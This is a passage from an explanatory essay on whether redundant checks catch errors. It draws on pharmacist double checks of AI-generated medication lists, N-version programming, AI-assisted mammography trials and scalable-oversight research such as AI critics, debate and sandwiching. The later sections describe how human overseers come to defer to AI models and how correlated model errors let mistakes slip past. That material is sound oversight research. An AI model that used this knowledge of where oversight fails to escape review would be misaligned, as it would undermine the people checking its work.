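Each pharmacist caught 60 of the 100 errors. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 16, but both missed 28. The second pharmacist caught 12 of the first one's 40 misses, which is the 30% in the example. Because that estimate rests on only 40 misses, its 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 45%, so between 4.4 and 6.6 harmful lists a day could remain.

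Two people working independently can miss the same errors because some errors are harder to see than others. In the earlier seeded-error example, pharmacists caught 90% of the errors that were visible on the list but only 30% of missing drugs. Suppose the day's 20 errors are split evenly between the two types. The first pharmacist overlooks one visible error and seven missing drugs. A second pharmacist with the same detection rates then overlooks, on average, 0.1 of the remaining visible errors and 4.9 of the remaining missing drugs, which leaves 5 harmful lists instead of 3.2.

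A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better second check. Suppose a pharmacy technician looks only for missing drugs, starting from the patient's old prescriptions. The technician finds 80% of missing drugs and happens to notice 20% of the other errors, or 50% of errors overall. That is worse than the pharmacist's 60%, but only 2.2 harmful lists a day get past both of them.

| Second check | Harmful lists released per day |
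|---|---|
| None | 8.0 |
| Pharmacist who catches 30% of the first one's misses | 5.6 |
| Pharmacist with the same strengths and weaknesses | 5.0 |
| Independent pharmacist who catches 60% | 3.2 |
| Technician who looks for missing drugs | 2.2 |

The overlap can also determine whether the second check is worth paying for. After one check, 8 lists in 1,000 still contain a harmful error. At $2,000 of harm per error, catching 60% of those errors is worth $9.60 per list, while six minutes of a second pharmacist's time and the false alarms cost about $6.50. Catching 30% is worth only $4.80, so the hospital would lose money by checking every list twice. It could still benefit from a second check of only the 300 lists a day that include a high-risk drug. If these lists contain 70% of the remaining errors, a second check that catches 30% of them is worth about $11 per list.

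A second check also changes the number of false alarms, and the effect depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose the two pharmacists are independent and each wrongly changes 2% of good lists. If either can change a list, they will change about 39 good lists a day instead of about 20. If the hospital changes a list only when both object, false alarms almost disappear, but the hospital catches only 36% of the harmful lists, so nearly 13 a day go out, compared with 8 under a single pharmacist. Sending disagreements to a third person avoids both problems but adds work.

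### Separately written programs that share mistakes

The classic test of independence comes from software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority answer, so a mistake in one version does no harm as long as most of the others are right. Engineers who calculated the benefit assumed that the versions would fail independently.

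Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 results for that test differed from those of a trusted reference program.

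Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The students had made some of the same mistakes in geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot to check for 180. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, so attending different ones didn't help. The student with the most experience of this kind of programming also made several of the same mistakes as others.

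In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidate programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million tests. More than half of the 48 never failed. The others had 429 coincident failures, far more than the roughly 115 expected if they had failed independently.

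Using a different programming language or coding tool often didn't change which inputs caused failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Voting helped, but independent programs would have done far better. Independence predicts 115 coincidences across the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, or about 0.1 per pair. A group of three contains three pairs and gives a wrong result when any two of its programs fail together, so a group of independent programs should fail about 0.3 times per million. The actual average was more than 400 times higher.

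One very bad program also makes voting look more useful than it usually was. It failed 10,469 times, or 56% of all the failures of single programs. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, much closer to the 131 for voting. Voting did prevent the worst outcomes, since no group failed more than 419 times. It is therefore good protection when someone can't tell which program is the bad one.

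Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Most involved two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The right approach is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points lie almost in a line. This part of the specification was unambiguous but easy to get wrong. Ambiguity explains a smaller group of failures, in two conditions about angles. The specification did not define how to measure an angle, and the choice mattered in borderline cases because the programs compared numbers with limited precision.

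Knight and Leveson had considered the same explanation for their own experiment and rejected it. An earlier project had already exposed the ambiguities in the specification, and they judged that any that remained had caused none of the shared mistakes. Rewriting a specification can therefore remove some common-mode failures, in which supposedly separate components or checks fail on the same case, but not those that arise because people or models find the same step difficult.

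Both pharmacists at the hospital work from the same patient record, which serves as the specification. If another clinic prescribed a blood thinner and nobody entered it, two careful pharmacists will both approve a medication list without it. Adding a third pharmacist who reads the same record wouldn't help, but calling the patient's usual pharmacy might reveal the missing prescription.

A broader study of AI-written code suggests that using different models helps most. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models attempt 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time on average. A vote among five raised this to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five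 programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the language helped a little, and rewording the instructions hardly helped at all.

No combination of two models beat the best model alone. The strongest pair was right 97% of the time, while its better member was right 98% of the time on its own. Several of the models were small or already old when the study appeared, so the exact figures will become outdated. But an organisation considering combining models should first compare the combination with its best single model. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, which are often the cases where an organisation wants a backup.

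Some safety systems compare two versions of a program and treat disagreement as a sign of trouble, instead of voting. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Two programs are enough because nobody has to know which one is wrong, but this works only where stopping is safe. If both programs make the same mistake, they agree and the system keeps running. Knight and Leveson cite a report that about half of the European systems with this kind of redundancy turned out to have shared faults.

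### Double checks of medicines

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on this practice in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and found too little good evidence to say that two people prevent more errors than one.

In the most detailed study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital in Australia. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared it with the patient's record to find errors.

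Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. For 92.5% of these, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse told the other something that could influence the result, such as the dose they had worked out. Only 36 doses (1%) got an independent double check. The rest got an incomplete check or none.

Where policy required a double check, doses that got one had 11% lower odds of an error, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher). Where nurses could choose, doses that they double-checked had 29% lower odds of an error. Nurses who ask for help because something worries them may check more carefully than nurses who follow a rule. They may also differ in other ways from nurses who don't ask, so the study can't show that the check caused the lower odds.

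The study included only 36 independent checks, so it provides very little evidence about how well they work, though its results are often cited as evidence against double checks. It is better evidence that requiring two people doesn't by itself produce two judgements. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, but the hospital rarely got a second opinion from it.

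Each person in a double check can rely on the other. The nurse who prepares the dose may take less care because a colleague will check it. The colleague assumes that a competent nurse has already calculated the dose, hears "five milligrams" and looks for reasons why five is right. Both can sign in good faith although neither has worked out the dose independently. The first nurse's reliance on the check lowers *d*<sub>1</sub>, and the colleague's reliance on the first nurse lowers *d*<sub>2</sub>.

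The remedy is for each checker to reach a judgement before learning the other's. The second nurse works out the dose from the prescription and the child's weight without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then the two compare results. At the invented hospital, the second pharmacist should not see the first one's corrections or signature or, ideally, know whether the list has already been checked. The software can enforce this more reliably than a policy can, because colleagues on the same ward will naturally talk to each other.

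### When an added safeguard reduces safety

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that adding safeguards can make a system less safe. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan asks whether posting more guards at nuclear sites would make the sites more secure and describes three ways it could backfire.

The extra guards may themselves add to the danger. A larger force is more likely to include someone who would help a thief, and one insider can defeat the other guards' precautions. Guards may also do less when they believe others will act, which Sagan calls social shirking. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. It might store more dangerous material at a site because the site has more guards, which would offset the added protection.

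Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can reduce a system's reliability because it adds components that can fail. They also mention an aircraft that crashed when a single vibration disabled all three parts of a system built in triplicate for safety.

All three mechanisms could occur at the hospital. The second pharmacist may add errors to correct lists. The first may check less carefully. And a manager who knows that two people look at every list may cut the time for each of them, or keep using a model that makes too many mistakes.

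The formula shows how strong these effects would have to be for a second check to do more harm than good. Suppose the second pharmacist catches 30% of what the first one misses. If the first pharmacist's detection rate falls from 60% to below about 43%, more than 8 harmful lists go out each day, and patients would be safer with one pharmacist. Even if the first pharmacist's work doesn't change, the second removes only 2.4 harmful lists a day, so the second check does net harm if it introduces a harmful error into more than about one good list in 410. But if the second pharmacist catches 60% of all errors whatever the first one does, no more than 8 harmful lists a day would go out even if the first stopped checking.

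Sagan warns about what can happen but doesn't establish how often it does, and he doesn't reject redundancy altogether. His point about insiders is strongest when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards, and a pharmacist who makes honest mistakes isn't doing that. The hospital can test for shirking by using seeded errors to measure the first pharmacist's detection rate before and after it adds the second check. Without the earlier measurement, it might see the second pharmacist catching many errors and not notice that the first used to catch them.

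### Human and AI readers in breast screening

Breast screening offers the best evidence on combining people with AI as separate checks. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, colleagues usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading finds more cancers than a single reader but roughly doubles the work, and many countries are short of radiologists. Researchers have tried using AI to decide which mammograms need two readers, to replace one reader, and to add a third reading.

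The largest randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Lund University says the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

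Radiologists working with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and did 44% less reading. Some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, so a programme can find more cancers without missing fewer dangerous ones. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported a final result of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. Sánchez gives the ratio as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5%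 of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. It also tested the risk score and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Incorrect marks could have misled radiologists, as incorrect AI suggestions did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but any such harm was too small to cancel the overall gain.

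In ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any mammogram flagged by either radiologist or the AI went to discussion. Because every woman had all three readings, the researchers could work out what each combination would have found. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) reported the results for 55,581 women in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three together found 269.

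*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany's national programme. The AI labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the AI prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women when they used it.

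Women in PRAIM were not randomly assigned to the AI, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected the result. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found 22% more cancers with AI. Three randomised or paired trials gave a pooled gain of 13%, with an interval wide enough to include no gain. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that one would expect this pattern if differences between the groups had inflated the non-randomised results.

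A smaller German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI called Transpara purely as an extra check alongside ordinary double reading by two radiologists. Among 15,356 women, the radiologists found 105 cancers, and the AI led to the discovery of ten more.

| Study and arrangement | Cancers per 1,000 women with AI | Cancers per 1,000 women with double reading | Effect on work or recalls |
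|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI: AI chooses one or two readers and marks images | 6.4 | 5.0 | 44% less reading |
| ScreenTrustCAD: AI replaces one reader | 4.7 | 4.5 | One human reading instead of two |
| ScreenTrustCAD: AI is a third reader | 4.8 | 4.5 | No human reading saved |
| PRAIM: AI labels normal images and raises alerts | 6.7 | 5.7 | Recalls fell from 38.3 to 37.4 per 1,000 |
| Lehnen and colleagues: AI is a third reader | 7.5 | 6.8 | Recalls rose from 44.9 to 54.6 per 1,000 |

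The rows come from different populations, so it is fairer to compare the two columns within a row than to compare rows. MASAI has the strongest design for judging a whole programme. ScreenTrustCAD and the study by Lehnen and colleagues are better for seeing how human and AI errors overlap, because their radiologists made their first judgements without the AI.

In the data from Lehnen and colleagues, one radiologist found, on average, 88 of the 115 known cancers and missed 23.5%. If two radiologists' misses were independent, the residual-error formula predicts that both would miss 0.235 × 0.235, or 5.5%, of the cancers. The two radiologists actually both missed the same 10 of the 115, or 8.7%. The true rate must be higher if both radiologists and the AI missed any cancers, since nobody counted those.

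The AI had different strengths. It found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, a type that often spreads through the breast without forming a clear lump, while the average radiologist found seven. But it missed four of 12 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist missed two. These numbers are small, and the difference for triple-negative cancers could easily be chance. Still, these different strengths may help explain why one radiologist and the AI together would have found 110 or 111 of the cancers, compared with 105 for two radiologists, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

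A third reader also raised more false alarms. Mammograms sent to discussion rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. Of the 149 additional women recalled, ten had cancer and 139 did not. A false alarm can put women off screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an American analysis of more than 3.5 million screenings, in which 77% of women came back for their next screening after a correct all-clear, compared with 61% after a false alarm that led to an early follow-up.

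The extra cancers may also be less dangerous than average. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm. So whether finding ten more cancers is worth 139 more false alarms depends partly on how those ten would have developed, which a study that ends at diagnosis can't show.

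Policy has begun to follow the results of MASAI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Italian guideline now suggests using AI to decide whether one or two people read each mammogram. A UK trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether AI can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

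The Italian approach uses the second reader where the risk is highest, much as the hospital might reserve its second pharmacist for lists with a high-risk drug. Its weakness is that the same AI produces both the risk score and the marks on the image. If the AI overlooks a cancer, it may leave the spot unmarked and also give the mammogram a low score, so that no second reader checks it. MASAI's interval-cancer result is reassuring because it includes the effect of such failures.

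### Why screening can count what it misses

Few other fields could have produced these numbers. Radiologists answer nearly the same question about hundreds of thousands of women. A biopsy settles whether a suspicious finding is cancer, and cancer registries record later diagnoses in women who got a clear result. Programmes with double reading also keep each reader's separate judgement of every mammogram, so researchers can see how often one reader catches what the other missed.

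Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such records from Norway in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Radiologists had found 737 cancers in 117,709 screening examinations. Follow-up identified another 200 within two years, which the programme would otherwise not have known about. Screening had therefore caught 79% of the 937 cancers.

An interval cancer isn't always a reader's mistake. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers in Switzerland. For 82 of the women, the radiologists could find no sign of cancer even though they knew it had appeared later. Another human reader could have helped with at most the other 37. For the 82, a programme would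 need a different source of evidence, such as an MRI scan or more frequent screening. An AI might also pick up signs that people can't see, but a high score won't lead to a diagnosis unless further tests find something.

The hospital has no comparable record of its mistakes. If a patient has a stroke because a blood thinner was missing from the list, the patient may go to another hospital, where doctors may attribute the stroke to old age. The hospital could find some of its mistakes by linking its lists to later admissions and asking experts to reread the lists of patients who came back. It would still miss errors in the lists of patients who died at home, went elsewhere or were not harmed. Seeded errors are therefore more important for the hospital than for a screening programme.

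Following patients also takes time. MASAI finished recruiting in 2022 and published its interval-cancer result in 2026. By then, the company that made the AI used in the trial had released a newer version.

### When a new version shifts the scores

Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of such an update by running two versions of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. According to the manufacturer, version 1.7 used the same algorithm as the AI in MASAI. Version 2.1 has been available since December 2024. Both versions score each examination from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest risk).

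| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations with a score of 10 | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Examinations with a score of 1 | 14,347 | 10,563 |
| Cancers found at screening with a score of 10 | 642 of 737 | 689 of 737 |
| Interval cancers with a score of 10 | 90 of 200 | 89 of 200 |
| Radiologists' false alarms with a score of 10 | 774 of 3,071 | 963 of 3,071 |

The new version is better at recognising the cancers that radiologists found, but it would change the workflow of a programme that kept its old rules. If every examination with a score of 10 went to two readers, the update would send them about 5% more examinations. If examinations with a score of 1 needed no human reader, people would have to read 3,784 that they could previously have skipped. The AI's scores would also match more of the radiologists' false alarms, which might make those alarms harder to dismiss in discussion.

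Totals can hide changes in individual cases. The number of interval cancers with a score of 10 fell by one, from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had moved up to a score of 10 and 24 had moved down from it. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 moved up and 11 moved down. If only mammograms with a score of 10 got a second reader, those 11 women would have lost theirs because of an update that improved the AI overall. A single reader would probably have caught at least three of the 11 cancers, since both radiologists had considered them suspicious.

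A programme can prepare for an update by running the new version on old mammograms whose outcomes it knows, then choosing new cut-offs before the version goes live. It should use its own mammograms, because Ciurescu and colleagues found that AI accuracy varied too much between studies for a programme to assume it will match the published average.

The hospital faces the same problem with its medication lists, even if none of its rules depend on a score. Its technician was the best second check because half of the errors were missing drugs. Suppose that after an update the model still produces 20 harmful lists a day, but 18 contain an error that is visible on the list and only two lack a drug. If everyone's detection rates stay the same, adding the technician after the first pharmacist would leave 1.7 harmful lists a day undetected, while adding a second pharmacist would leave 1.2. The model's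 error rate would not change, so the hospital would have to look at the types of error to find out that a second pharmacist had become the better check.

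## Using another AI to help the reviewer

A pharmacist may be able to check that a chemotherapy dose fits the patient's weight but not whether the drug suits the tumour. A second pharmacist with the same training would have the same difficulty. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of how people can reliably judge AI work that is beyond their own skill. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to checking many outputs.

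Most proposed solutions use AI to help with the judging. An AI can point out possible errors, two AIs can argue opposite sides before a human judge, or people can split the work into parts they can check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that all these methods still depend on a human whose judgement can fail.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can't tell whether an AI's help worked unless someone knows the right answer. Sandwiching avoids this by using questions that experts can answer but the participants can't, with an AI whose ability lies between the two groups'. The participants answer with the AI's help, and researchers score their answers against the experts'. The hospital could ask general pharmacists to judge cancer prescriptions with an AI's help, then compare their decisions with those of cancer specialists.

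In an early test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. They may have talked for longer about harder questions. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that much of the gain came from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy can produce better results than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never notices a mistake by the model, but the advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

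Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's initial answer was right for three of the four. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer. The help therefore improved their answers without making them a useful check on the model.

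### An AI that points out errors

An AI critic receives a task and a finished answer, and returns comments on what may be wrong. The reviewer then decides which comments are right. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI experiment that trained models to criticise summaries of texts. The comments helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had put in the summaries to mislead readers.

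A critic could help the hospital's pharmacist find drugs missing from the list. It might quote a current prescription for a blood thinner and point out that the drug isn't listed. The pharmacist can confirm both points in seconds, so the comment works as a certificate for the error. But if the critic makes no comment, the pharmacist learns much less, because the critic may have overlooked a missing drug too.

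McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, an AI critic, on computer code. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than other programmers did, even though the programmers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. In a second test, on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than programmers working alone, but they also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial complaints. These assisted reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer false complaints, so the programmers mainly contributed by removing bad comments.

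False alarms of this kind take time and can do harm. Suppose the pharmacists have finished their review and 8 harmful lists remain. A critic identifies the error in 4 of them but also raises mistaken objections to 98 good lists. At two minutes per comment, the pharmacists need 3.4 hours a day to go through all 102, which costs $204. If they correct the 4 harmful lists, they save $8,000, far more than the extra review costs. But if the mistaken objections lead them to introduce harmful errors into more than 4 of the good lists, patients would be safer without the critic.

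What the AI shows the reviewer also matters. Jain and colleagues asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. So the researchers gave those sentences to people and tested nine kinds of AI help, with about 70 people in each group.

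Unaided people in this round scored 69.3%. Those who saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected from web pages scored 73.3%, and this was the only help that raised accuracy significantly. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong. The best arrangement used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who saw the selected passages. It was right 91.3% of the time, better than the AI or people alone.

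As people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The selected passages then no longer gave a significant benefit, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A hospital that introduces a critic should repeat its seeded-error test after a few months, because a critic that helps new pharmacists may make them less accurate once they have experience.

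### Two AIs that argue before a judge

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may need to check only the point they disagree on. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the proposal's mathematical argument that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can answer any question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, whose "yes" answers have certificates, and probably many more. One PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A full proof may have to cover every possible reply. In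 a debate, the two sides take turns naming their best moves, and the judge only has to check who wins that one game.

Real debaters aren't perfect, and the method also assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The first human experiments used short debates about stories and found no benefit. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see. Judges did better with a debate than with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges made many of their errors under consultancy because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

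*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest large experiment, which tested non-experts on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Under consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The whole project, including several other arrangements, had 507 participants.

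Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison with consultancy also favours debate more than it would in a hospital, because an adviser who is wrong half the time is useless to someone who simply agrees, while the hospital's model produces a good medication list 98% of the time. And because judges chose between two statements, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether debate raised detection, lowered false alarms or did both.

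Other results are mixed. Judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were right about 70.1% of claims about COVID-19 after a debate. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, showing people two opposing analyses made no clear difference. Recchia and colleagues gave half of their 192 participants arguments for both answers before they talked with the model. The arguments didn't raise overall accuracy, but people who saw them did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Debate may therefore be most useful for stopping people from deferring to a single fluent answer.

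AI judges are not a dependable replacement for a human judge. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best at a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. All four games worked less well as the AI grew stronger.

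### Splitting the work into parts

A person who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its parts. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied this idea to entire books. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People could judge each step by comparing a summary with the short texts it came from, without reading the whole book. The project showed that the approach could work on a large task. However, if the summary of one passage leaves out an important fact, people who check only the later steps won't see that it is missing.

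According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), splitting helps only if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. Experts may still disagree about some parts. For a medication list, checking the dose of each drug is easier than judging whether the whole list is safe. But two correctly dosed drugs can be dangerous together, and questions about the listed drugs won't reveal a missing one. The hospital would need separate questions about interactions and omissions.

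Splitting a claim into smaller facts can make a review worse. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) had 233 people check ten factual claims with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. One group judged each claim in a single step and scored 71%. Another first judged three smaller facts that together made up the claim, and scored 66%. A third group, which also had to rate how useful each supporting document was, scored 62% and reported the most mental effort.

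Recchia and colleagues tried something similar in a second study. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each, along with GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right, and asked them to research each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also got a list of smaller questions to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong.

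Splitting worked better when people got only the difficult parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini divided questions into parts, answered them, asked people about the parts where it had low confidence, and then combined the answers. Compared with people working alone, this raised accuracy by 10 points on factual searches, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on very hard exam questions, though these gains come from small sets of questions. Accuracy did not improve on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers think the parts covered what a conversation was about but missed whether someone in it was being deceptive.

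### Whether the help catches errors

Help that makes people more accurate on average may only make them agree more often with an AI that is usually right. One can check this by measuring their accuracy separately on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. If the AI's answer is the output under review, higher accuracy on the cases it got wrong means people catch more of its errors, and lower accuracy on the cases it got right means they raise more false alarms. The table includes another method that Xu and colleagues tested, in which people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

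| Help | Compared with | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected passages (Jain and colleagues) | No help | Rose from 71.3% to 79.3% | 61.5% to 64.0% (not significant) |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | No help | Rose from 71.3% to about 86% | Fell significantly |
| The AI's two most likely answers (Xu and colleagues) | No help | Rose by 17.4 points | Rose by 5.3 points (not significant) |
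| Three smaller facts per claim (He and colleagues) | One-step review with the same AI advice | Fell from 86.5% to 79.7% | 34.0% to 34.4% |
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Conversation with the AI alone | No clear loss | Rose |

Only showing people arguments for both answers clearly improved their performance when the AI was wrong, and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Splitting claims into smaller facts raised false alarms from about 13% to 20% and left detection almost unchanged. It helped people with two of the three claims on which the AI was wrong, but hurt them on the third, where two of the AI's three intermediate answers were also misleading. The last column matters most for a hospital whose model is usually right.

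### When a second model adds information

A critic is useful only if it catches errors that the first model and the pharmacist missed. Two AI models from different makers can still make the same mistakes, much as separately written programs do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so picking among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time.

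Models shared more mistakes when they came from the same company or were more accurate. Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key, which would make two correct models look wrong together. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. Applied to medication lists, their formula gives the share of harmful lists that both models miss:

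shared misses = *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> + *r* × √[*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>) × *m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)]

Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the shares each model misses, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. The first part is the overlap expected by chance, as in the residual-error formula for independent checks. The second is the extra overlap that occurs because the same cases are difficult for both models.

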